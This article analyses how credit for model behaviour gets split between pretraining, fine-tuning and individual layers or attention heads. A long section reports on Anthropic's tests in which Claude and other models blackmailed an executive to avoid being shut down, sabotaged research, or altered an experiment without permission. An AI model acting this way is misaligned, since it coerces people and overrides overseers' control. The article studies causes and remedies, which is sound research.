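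Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems only. With longer training, the model solved more and more of the problems that the starting model had failed, but overall pass@128 fell because it forgot how to solve easy ones. This forgetting outweighs the gains on a benchmark full of problems the base model can already solve, whereas on an unfamiliar task there is less to forget.

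Selecting problems that a model failed exaggerates later gains, because the same model would solve a few of them by chance on a second try. But training on the full dataset didn't bring the same improvement, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

| Study | Comparison it treats as decisive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Trained and base models, both with many attempts | The base model solves more |
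| Zhang and colleagues | The same base model with different reinforcement learning data, and the reverse | New ability appears only just beyond what pretraining covered |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Trained model with 16 attempts, base model with 1,024 | The trained model solves problems the base model doesn't |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Only the problems the starting model failed | The trained model solves more of them over time |

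Nguyen and colleagues also tested the missing case, reinforcement learning without pretraining, by using a task simple enough to learn from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to train small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting either from random weights or from a network pretrained on some digits much more than others. Even an untrained network is sometimes right, because there are only ten possible answers, so there are correct answers to reward. Pass@k fell in the pretrained networks but not in those that started from random weights. In this task, the narrowing came from the combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning. If every network had been pretrained, the narrowing would have seemed to come from reinforcement learning alone.

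## A worked case: where did Claude's blackmail come from?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. A year later its researchers concluded that the behaviour came largely from pretraining, and that safety training hadn't covered the kind of situation where it appeared. They had access to Claude's base models, but most of their experiments measured what reduces blackmail rather than what produced it.

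### The test and the three hypotheses

In the test, Claude handles email for an invented company called Summit Bridge. It learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80%. In an earlier version of the test, in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said the replacement AI shared its values, according to an extract quoted by Willison.

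Such similar rates across developers make a mistake specific to Anthropic less likely. They don't favour pretraining over fine-tuning as the cause, because the developers probably used similar text and methods to one another at both stages.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, listed three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging the behaviour.
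2. Other training, such as training for capabilities, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had gaps, so in these situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the gaps in Claude 4's safety training were "largely responsible" for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, while in the test Claude reads and sends emails on its own. They suggest that the model continues the prompt as if it were the start of a dramatic story, and acts as an AI in such a story would be likely to act.

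Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, gives only two hypotheses. Either post-training accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour came from pretraining and post-training failed to discourage it. This leaves out bad generalisation from capability training, the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

### Changing the AI's name

In a related test that tempts an AI to sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI different names. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than as Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.

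These runs used the same model and differed only in the name. The result fits the idea that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character. It doesn't show where the bad behaviour under other names came from, because that behaviour also came from the fine-tuned model. Repeating the test on checkpoints from before and after each stage of training would be more informative.

### Better documents, same fine-tuning

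To test the role of pretraining, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on extra documents and then fine-tuned it on a generic set of chats. A comparison model got the same fine-tuning without the extra documents. The first documents they tried were 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. These stories significantly reduced misbehaviour, even though they were not specifically about blackmail. With a much larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

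The starting rate of 65% supports the researchers' view. The model had received only light fine-tuning, yet it chose blackmail in most runs, so the behaviour didn't need the full post-training process. However, the generic chats came from Anthropic's production reinforcement learning data, so they could have passed on something from later training.

The fall to 19% shows that additional documents can counteract the behaviour. Nobody removed the stories about evil AI, so the result doesn't show whether they caused it.

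| Blackmail rate | No added documents | Constitution documents and stories added |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text includes stories about evil AI | 65% | 19% |
| Pretraining text without those stories | Not measured | Not measured |

The stories would account for 55 of the 65 points if a model pretrained without them had a blackmail rate of 10%, but for only 5 if its rate were 60%. The two measured figures are compatible with either rate.

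In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, Simon Lermen offers two other explanations that fit the same data. Claude may have drawn on stories of people blackmailing people, casting itself as a disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and it knew from its general knowledge that blackmail could serve that drive. In either case, a large amount of text about well-behaved AIs could have overwhelmed the tendency to blackmail. The first explanation still puts the source in pretraining, but in different text.

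One reply to Lermen was that the experiment shows pretraining-style text still affects behaviour after standard fine-tuning, which makes Anthropic's explanation plausible. That seems right, but the experiment supports a role for pretraining in general much more than a role for stories about evil AI.

### Removing text about AI

The closest experiment to the missing one comes from outside Anthropic. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that differed only in what it contained about AI. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources had matching documents in the added data, while those drawn from textbooks did not.

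| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

On the article questions, removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points, while adding documents about aligned AI lowered it by 36, even though the negative text was still there. How much a fix helps can therefore be a poor guide to how much the suspected cause contributed. The filter also removed neutral and positive text about AI, so the 14 points can't all be attributed to stories about evil AI. About two-thirds of the misaligned choices remained after filtering, though some may reflect indecision, since a model choosing at random would make the misaligned choice half the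 time.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AI had behaved the worst of the four before fine-tuning, but afterwards it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target.

The experiment involved training only one model of each kind, without reinforcement learning. The models also couldn't use tools, so they couldn't attempt anything like the Summit Bridge test. The results make it more believable that AI-related text contributed to Claude's blackmail, but they don't show how much.

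### Better answers, same pretraining

Other experiments kept pretraining the same and gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra fine-tuning. Their rates are averages over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), so they aren't comparable with the 65% and 19% above.

| Extra fine-tuning for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios similar to the tests, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
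| Refusals with better ethical reasoning, about 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same method, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The gap between 15% and 3% comes from a fairly clean comparison. Both versions used the same kind of prompts, and the assistant resisted the temptation in every example. For the better version, the researchers generated the answers with extra instructions, such as to think carefully and oppose deception, then deleted those instructions before training. These answers discussed ethics more instead of just ignoring the temptation. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples per dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

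The advice dataset changes more features at once. The user faces the dilemma instead of the AI, and Claude only gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues call it 28 times more efficient, which matches the ratio of 85 million to 3 million tokens. This is good evidence that the data works well, but the comparison can't show which feature is responsible.

These results and the document experiments show that a developer can intervene during either fine-tuning or pretraining. They don't show which stage produced the behaviour, because inferring the source from a successful fix would point to fine-tuning here and to pretraining in the document experiments.

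A fix may not remove the general tendency to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this evaluation. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a different simulation, Opus 4.6 blocked or altered an experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time.

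### The 19-fold reduction

Kutasov and colleagues made the advice dataset in six steps. They divided the constitution into sections, generated scenarios, and had Claude draft and then revise the user's message. Claude then answered the message and rewrote its answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution. The misalignment rate was 2% without the revision of the user's message, which was within the margin of error, and 19% without the rewriting of the answer. They wrote that the rewriting step alone "accounts for a 19x reduction in misalignment rate".

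This is a removed-first figure. It compares the full process, at about 1%, with the same process minus the rewriting. That is a good reason to keep the rewriting, but the same method would give other steps just as much credit. Without any scenarios there would be no dataset, and the rate would return to 22%, so the scenarios would get credit for a 22-fold reduction. That is the reduction from the whole process, so the figures for the rewriting and the scenarios can't be separate shares of it.

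The multiple also depends heavily on the very small rate for the full process. If the true rate were 2% instead of 1%, the rewriting would account for a 9.5-fold reduction instead of a 19-fold one, but its contribution in percentage points would only fall from 18 to 17.

The figure also applies only to the model that wrote the data, Claude Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine answering and rewriting. If a newer model's first answer were good enough, removing the rewriting step would change little, so it would get almost no credit.

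### The case against the other two hypotheses

To see whether improvements would last, Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a smaller Claude model reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. One version had received only generic fine-tuning. The other three had first trained on constitution documents, after which one received the same generic fine-tuning, one trained on examples focused on harmlessness, and one trained on answers about Claude's values.

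The versions that started better aligned kept their lead, and alignment improved during the run even in the version with only generic fine-tuning. This is good evidence against the first hypothesis, because if harmlessness training encouraged blackmail, more of it should have made the model worse. Anthropic's public version adds that a scaled-down run of its post-training, focused on alignment data, reduced misalignment only slightly and soon stopped helping, as the researchers would expect if the training had a gap.

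Kutasov and colleagues also count the results against the capability hypothesis, but the results are much weaker evidence here. The reinforcement learning used only harmlessness tasks, so it couldn't reveal a side effect of learning to code or use tools. Such side effects are possible. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Llama model on artificial examples of tool use made it leak information more often in tests from the same family as Anthropic's, and that filtering the examples didn't meaningfully reduce the effect. But blackmail stayed below 3% and the model wasn't Claude, so the study only shows that the hypothesis needs a direct test.

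The most direct test of the gap added tool definitions and more varied instructions to some of the harmlessness tasks but kept the users' requests the same. The tools were of no use for the requests, but the model still improved faster on the misalignment tests, an improvement Kutasov and colleagues call "small but significant". The gap therefore seems real, though tool definitions alone probably wouldn't have closed it.

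### Source and failure to correct

"Pretraining supplied the tendency" and "fine-tuning failed to remove it" can both be true, because the first compares Claude with a model whose pretraining lacked some of the text, while the second compares Claude's actual fine-tuning with better fine-tuning.

The evidence for the second is strong, since better fine-tuning cut the average rate from 22% to about 1%. The evidence that pretraining supplied the tendency is reasonable but less direct, and rests mainly on the high blackmail rate after light fine-tuning. There is much less evidence that stories about evil AI were the main source within pretraining.

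Anthropic's post on X made a stronger claim than the technical article. Palat quotes the post in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* as saying that the company believed the "original source" of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". It added that post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better. The technical article says only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, and presents the return to pretraining habits as a hypothesis.

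Headlines dropped most of the remaining caution. Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), names a single cause in its title but also describes the changes to training. The Next Web's headline also names a single cause, but its article says it is hard to know whether the explanation is complete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is more careful, using both "primarily the result" and the researchers' own "most likely". IFLScience reported that the name experiment showed a rise in blackmail, but the technical article describes it as a test of research sabotage.

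Much of the simplification therefore began with Anthropic. Anyone who read only the X post could reasonably have thought the company had traced the blackmail to particular kinds of text.

### Experiments that could separate the hypotheses

Researchers would need to remove each suspected cause, keep the rest of the training the same, and run the blackmail test on the resulting model. If only one hypothesis were true, they would expect the following changes in the blackmail rate.

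| What the researchers remove | If harmlessness training encouraged blackmail | If capability training produced it | If pretraining supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmlessness training | Falls | Little change | Little change or a rise |
| Capability training | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Stories about evil AI | Little change | Little change | Falls if these stories were the source |
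| Stories about people blackmailing people | Little change | Little change | Falls if these stories were the source |

Anthropic could run the first two comparisons from an existing base model. Kutasov and colleagues describe training with and without a suspect reinforcement learning task as a standard check. Removing stories is harder because it requires a new pretraining run. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an AI chip, and a Claude model would take far more.

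Researchers could use less compute by adding equal amounts of evil-AI stories, human blackmail stories or unrelated fiction to copies of one base model's training, then fine-tuning all the copies in the same way. Tice and colleagues found that documents added in the last 1% of base training could still change behaviour substantially. The experiment would show which kinds of story can raise the blackmail rate, but not which kind did so in Claude. Even full pretraining runs that each left out one kind could miss the source if evil-AI stories and human blackmail stories were each enough to produce the behaviour, so the researchers would also need a model trained without either.

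## Earlier or later layers: how the direction of testing shifts the credit

Researchers can test the parts of a finished network with far less computation than retraining it would take. They can switch off a layer, reset it or swap it for another and see at once what changes. But layers, unlike data sources, always act in the same order, so an early layer affects the output largely through later ones.

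### Direct and total effects

A layer's total effect is the change in the network's output when a researcher switches the layer on and lets the later layers recalculate. Its direct effect is the change when the researcher holds the later layers' outputs fixed. A layer can have a direct effect in the many networks with skip connections, which carry its output past the later layers.

Suppose a network has two layers, and a final step combines their outputs, a and b, into a score:

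score = 2a + b + ab

Layer 1's output, a, is 1 when the layer is on and 0 when it is off. Layer 2's output, b, is 3 when layer 1 is on and 1 when it is off. Switching on layer 1 therefore raises the score from 1 to 8, a total effect of 7. To find the direct effect, the researcher has to choose a value at which to hold layer 2's output.

| | Layer 2 held at 1, its output when layer 1 is off | Layer 2 held at 3, its output when layer 1 is on |
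|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 off | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 1 on | 4 | 8 |

Holding layer 2 at 1 gives a direct effect of 4 − 1 = 3 and leaves 4 for the path through layer 2. Holding it at 3 gives a direct effect of 8 − 3 = 5 and leaves 2. The interaction, 8 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, goes to whichever path the researcher adds last.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a treatment works partly through another variable, called a mediator. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) uses the example of a trial in which quitting smoking reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. In 1992 Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" as the effect of quitting if blood pressure stayed at the level it would have had without quitting. In the network, the figure of 3 is the pure direct effect. The figure of 5 is the "total direct effect", which is still a direct effect but includes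 the interaction. As *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) explains, the two are equal if there is no interaction.

A researcher can also hold the mediator at any other chosen value. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) calls the resulting effect a controlled direct effect. Many ablations set a layer's output to zero. Holding layer 2 at zero gives layer 1 a direct effect of 2, which is a third result for the same network.

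Nobody can observe a person who has quit smoking but has the blood pressure of someone who hasn't, so epidemiologists need extra assumptions to estimate pure effects. With a network, a researcher can measure all four scores in the table by recording layer 2's output in one run and inserting it into another. The total effect can be smaller than the direct effect, as in the Hydra effect, where later layers compensate for part of an ablation.

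### Resetting layers from the output down

The direction of testing became controversial in research on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map should change if the network loses what it has learned. They replaced trained weights with random ones in two ways. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works back towards the input, leaving each layer random as it goes. Independent randomization randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the others as trained.

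Independent randomization measures each layer's contribution when that layer is removed first. Cascading randomization does this only for the output layer, and measures every other layer after all the layers above it have been removed.

The two procedures gave similar results. Maps made with two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed, whichever layers were randomized. Maps based on the plain gradient (how much the classifier's score changes when a pixel changes slightly) did change. With some other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative pixels disappeared almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the two Guided methods were unsuitable for explaining what a model has learned.

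Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected that cascading randomization leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. Strong signals from those layers usually still dominate after passing through random weights. By their theorem, if one group of signals is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, there is at most about a 3% chance that the stronger group makes a positive contribution and the weaker group makes a larger one. Skip connections also carry signals past the random layers unchanged. A map that hardly changes may therefore be accurate, because the network still relies on much the same parts of the image.

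Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by blurring the regions each map highlighted and measuring how much the classifier's score fell. Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients on this test, the reverse of their ranking under cascading randomization. Binder and colleagues still accept randomization as a yes-or-no check on whether a map depends on the weights at all, but not as a way to rank methods.

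Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, recommend randomizing from the input layer onward instead, or comparing the trained network only with a fully random one. Starting from the input removes the strong early signals, but it isn't neutral either, because a random first layer scrambles what every later layer receives. The order doesn't matter when every layer is randomized, but that comparison gives no information about individual layers.

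### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset one layer at a time and measured the network's accuracy instead of its saliency maps. They either restored the layer's random weights from before training or drew new ones.

In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its initial weights, from before training, did serious damage, but resetting any other layer did little. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Both kinds of weights are untrained, so how much the upper layers seemed to matter depended on which kind was used. The initial weights probably did less harm because later layers had learned to work with weights close to them.

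Larger image classifiers had more layers that seemed not to matter. In a network with 152 layers, resetting one block of layers to its initial weights raised the error rate only from 8.54% to 8.74% on average. But resetting all the blocks that could be reset separately generally did much more damage. These blocks were at least partly redundant, so each got almost no credit when it was reset first. About half the blocks could be reset at once if they were chosen carefully, for example by taking every other block.

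Zhang and colleagues also trained networks in which most of these blocks kept their original weights throughout training. The 152-layer network then had an error rate of 9.17%, much lower than after resetting them together. Tian found a similar gap between ablation and retraining.

### Reading information from each layer

Researchers can also examine what a layer's output contains without changing the layer. In probing, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb, from a layer's activations (the numbers it outputs). Giving all the credit to the first layer at which the probe succeeds ignores any improvements later layers make on what that layer provides.

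Researchers often compare a probe on a layer with a probe on a baseline, such as the word vectors that enter the network. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a different comparison:

standard probing: performance(layer) − performance(baseline)

conditional probing: performance(baseline and layer together) − performance(baseline)

Suppose a probe on the baseline labels 90 of 100 words correctly, because their part of speech is obvious from the words themselves. A probe on a later layer labels only the other 10 correctly. Standard probing gives the layer a score of 10 − 90 = −80, which makes it look useless. If a probe on the baseline and the layer together labels all 100 correctly, conditional probing gives the layer a score of 100 − 90 = 10, which is its contribution when added last.

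Hewitt and colleagues tried both methods on ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. They measured, in bits, how much part-of-speech information a simple probe could use. Standard probing gave 0.20 for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline was therefore a loss of information already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a larger model, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also lasted into much deeper layers than standard probing suggested. For sentiment and the names of people and places, conditioning didn't change the trend across RoBERTa's layers.

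The baseline here was only the input, not all the earlier layers. Strictly, a layer can't add information that the earlier layers lack, because the network calculates its output from theirs. It can only make the information easier to extract. How much a layer adds therefore depends on the probe as well as the order, and if the probe on the input were powerful enough, no later layer would add anything.

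Successful probing also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their fine-tuned versions whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until they were fine-tuned. Researchers would therefore credit pretraining with the ability if they looked only at the probes, but fine-tuning if they looked only at the answers.

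### Swapping layers between base and fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model has the same number and arrangement of layers as its base model, so researchers can combine early layers from one with late layers from the other. This lets them fill all four cells of a factorial design without new training. The two causes in this design are the changes that fine-tuning made to the early layers and the changes it made to the late layers, rather than pretraining and fine-tuning as a whole.

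In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) built hybrids from five pairs of base and fine-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, joining the earlier layers of one model to the later layers of the other at about 60% of their depth. Zhou ran both original models on the same prompt until they chose different next tokens, then measured how strongly each hybrid preferred the fine-tuned model's choice to the base model's. The measurements were in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

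| Early layers | Effect of replacing the base model's late layers with fine-tuned ones |
|---|---|
| Base model | +0.759 logits |
| Fine-tuned model | +2.439 logits |

Inserting the fine-tuned late layers into the base model gives them a credit of 0.759, less than a third of the 2.439 they get when the original late layers are restored in the fine-tuned model. The interaction is the difference, 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680. It was positive in all five pairs and remained so when Zhou moved the cut, though it fell to 0.34 when only the final layer was swapped.

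Late layers can have a large effect that depends little on the early ones. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers added 3.430 logits on mathematics prompts when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.275 when they followed OpenMath2's own. The order of testing therefore changed the late layers' credit by only 0.155 logits.

Released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment that trained two versions of each model to give the same answers in the same formats. One version received ordinary instructions, such as a request for a particular format, and the other received made-up codes. Both followed the requests almost perfectly. The codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because the early layers first had to learn what the codes meant.

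In Llama, however, the interaction was negative on average with both ordinary instructions (−4.9) and codes (−0.7), so the late layers got more credit when added first, the opposite of the pattern in the released models. Even when the answers are identical, the order of testing can change the credit by different amounts, and even in opposite directions.

These figures describe single choices of token, not whole answers. Zhou also selected the points where the models first disagreed, and the interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements. Still, the comparison shows that the claim "the late layers produced the change" is incomplete unless it specifies the state of the early layers.

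Which layers seem most important depends on the test. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning changed the weights most in the last layers, where probes also became much better at predicting the next token. But when they trained only part of a 7-billion-parameter model, training a middle block worked best. The model then scored 37.5% on a school mathematics test, compared with 28% when they spread about the same number of trainable weights over all the layers. They also cite layer swaps as evidence for the middle layers, but the swaps changed scores on a general knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which is weak evidence.

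*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) instead points to the first layers. Restoring the original weights in the first four of 32 layers lowered scores to below 25% for four of five fine-tuning datasets, while restoring any block of four middle layers left them between 53% and 60%. The middle blocks could still matter if they are redundant with one another, and restoring them all at once would test this. The drop from restoring the first layers may also come partly from a mismatch with the fine-tuned layers above.

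Swapping in either direction sometimes gives nearly the same result. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swapped attention patterns, which determine how much each position in a text draws on the others, between checkpoints that differed in how much cues in the prompt biased their answers. Swapping the patterns in the middle layers transferred 72% of the difference in one direction and 73% in the other for one family of models, and 61% and 62% for another. This agreement suggests that the patterns interacted little with the rest of the network.

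A change can begin in one place and be detectable later in another. Laubrock found that fine-tuning made models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. In the two models with suitable checkpoints, Laubrock swapped layers and traced this to weights in the early layers. But from the middle of the network onwards, swapping activations at the text no longer transferred the change, while swapping them at the question that followed did. The early layers had changed the judgement largely by altering what later layers calculated at the question.

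## Removing parts of a network one after another

To find out how a model does a particular task, researchers usually test small parts of it, such as single attention heads or the connections between them, and remove them one after another. They call the parts and connections that carry out the task a circuit. Each removal changes the network in which they test the next part, so the order can determine which parts look important.

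### Three heads and eight backups

The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They measure success by the answer margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

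A team led by Kevin Wang mapped the circuit for this task. It includes three name-mover heads in the late layers, which attend to the name Mary and raise its logit. The team also found eight backup name-movers, which contribute much more after researchers switch off the three primary heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports an average margin of 2.57 in its tests. Switching off the three primary heads lowered it by only 0.28, and switching off the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, but switching off all eleven lowered it by 1.30. How much of that loss is credited to each group depends on which one the researchers switch off first.

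| Order of removal | Loss credited to primary heads | Loss credited to backups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary heads, then backups | 0.28 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Backups, then primary heads | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

Whichever group is removed first gets less than a quarter of the credit. The interaction is 2.57 − 2.29 − 2.27 + 1.27 = −0.72, so the two groups are partly redundant, though removing either one alone still reduces the margin. Together they explain only part of the margin, since 1.27 remains after both are removed.

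*Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the joint damage as 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each of the eleven heads on its own (1.30 against 0.67). The joint damage is 2.2 times the sum of the effects of removing the two groups separately (0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58). The multiple therefore depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the heads.

Each head's direct effect on the margin distinguishes the backups from the primary heads, but the losses don't. The eight backups look slightly more important than the three primary heads if they are removed first.

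| Heads | Direct effect in the intact model | After removing the primary heads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The primary heads contribute the most to the margin in the intact model. When they are missing, the backups' contribution rises by about 1.1, which is the compensation they are named for. But the contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about 1.2, as they go from lowering the margin to raising it. The eight documented backups therefore account for only about half of the compensation among the heads.

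Larger models show similar self-repair. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced part of the effect to normalization layers and part to neurons that normally counteract a head but do so less when the head is missing. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

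### Finding a dormant backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, proposes a way to find backups by testing every head twice. A researcher first chooses a group of primary heads, then calculates a score for each remaining head:

score = size of the head's effect with the primary group removed − size of its effect with the group present

A head's effect is the change in the model's logits when the researcher switches that head off. Its size is the variance of that change across all possible next tokens, weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token. A head whose effect is the same size in both conditions scores zero, however large the effect is, while a backup head scores high because its effect grows.

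The second test is necessary because a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in the intact model. Suppose a network's output is

output = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 with the primary heads present and 0 without them, and b is 1 with the backup on and 0 with it off. A third part, n, is active but doesn't enter the formula. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b, so switching off the backup has no effect. Switching off n has no effect either. Tests based on gradients also fail, because a small change in b or n leaves the output at 1. Once the researcher removes the primary heads, the output equals b, so switching off the backup lowers it from 1 to 0. Switching off n still does nothing.

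In GPT-2 small, the method ranked the 141 heads outside the primary group. It scored a randomly chosen documented backup head above a randomly chosen other head with a probability of 0.941, compared with 0.5 by chance. The best standard method that tests heads only in the intact model reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the primary heads gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing effects before and after the removal.

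The ranking depends on which heads the researchers remove. They searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to the margin and effect on the output as a whole. When they removed these groups instead of the primary heads, the result fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

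To test whether the backups' response matters, the researchers switched off the primary heads and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't compensate. The margin fell by another 0.57. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90, although only four of those were documented backups. Some of the others may be unidentified backups.

The proof that tests on the intact model can fail covers only tests of a head's own activity and effect. Two other ways of examining the intact model found the documented backups about as well as the new method did. One was to search for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the primary heads (0.93). The other was to search for heads that attend to the correct name (0.96), which requires knowing in advance what a name-mover does. Real backups are also not completely dormant, since these eight already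 add 0.57 to the margin.

The result could be circular, because Wang's team originally identified the backups by removing the primary heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore built a second list of five dormant heads using only the intact model, and the method found those even more reliably (0.983). The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Across twelve tests of four mechanisms, the scores usually agreed with each head's contribution to self-repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

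### A backup or a standing influence?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that the parts that seem to compensate for a removed part were already counteracting it in the intact model. The word "backup" suggests a part that switches on when another fails, but in their account nothing switches on, and an ablation only releases the existing opposition.

One study tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct answer. The study set the core's activation to a series of values, rather than just switching it off, and measured what other parts contributed at each value.

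They describe each value as a dose. If m is the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement, then setting the neuron to the value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. When the model reads the true statement, leaving the activation at 6 is a dose of +1. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, is a dose of 0 and removes the information about which statement the model is reading. Setting it to 2 is a dose of −1 and supplies the signal for the false statement. An ordinary ablation switches the neuron off, setting its activation to 0. This is a dose of −2, which goes well beyond removing the signal. If the two activations were 5 and 4, the same ablation would be a dose of −9. Researchers who use the same ablation on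 every prompt may therefore be applying very different doses.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of the other parts contributed, by replacing its activation with the one it had on the partner statement and seeing how much the answer margin fell. Within the range from −1 to +1, they found that a part's contribution was close to a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the part's contribution at a dose of 0, and γ is a fixed slope. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A part with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

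An invented counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 at a dose of +1, 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. The same formula gives all three values, whereas a true switch would keep its contribution constant until the signal fell below some threshold, and then raise it. A researcher who compared only the intact model with an ablated one would see the counterweight go from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might well conclude that it had switched on.

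Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where the typical error was about 9% of the range of the part's contribution. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task followed the law, all of them counterweights.

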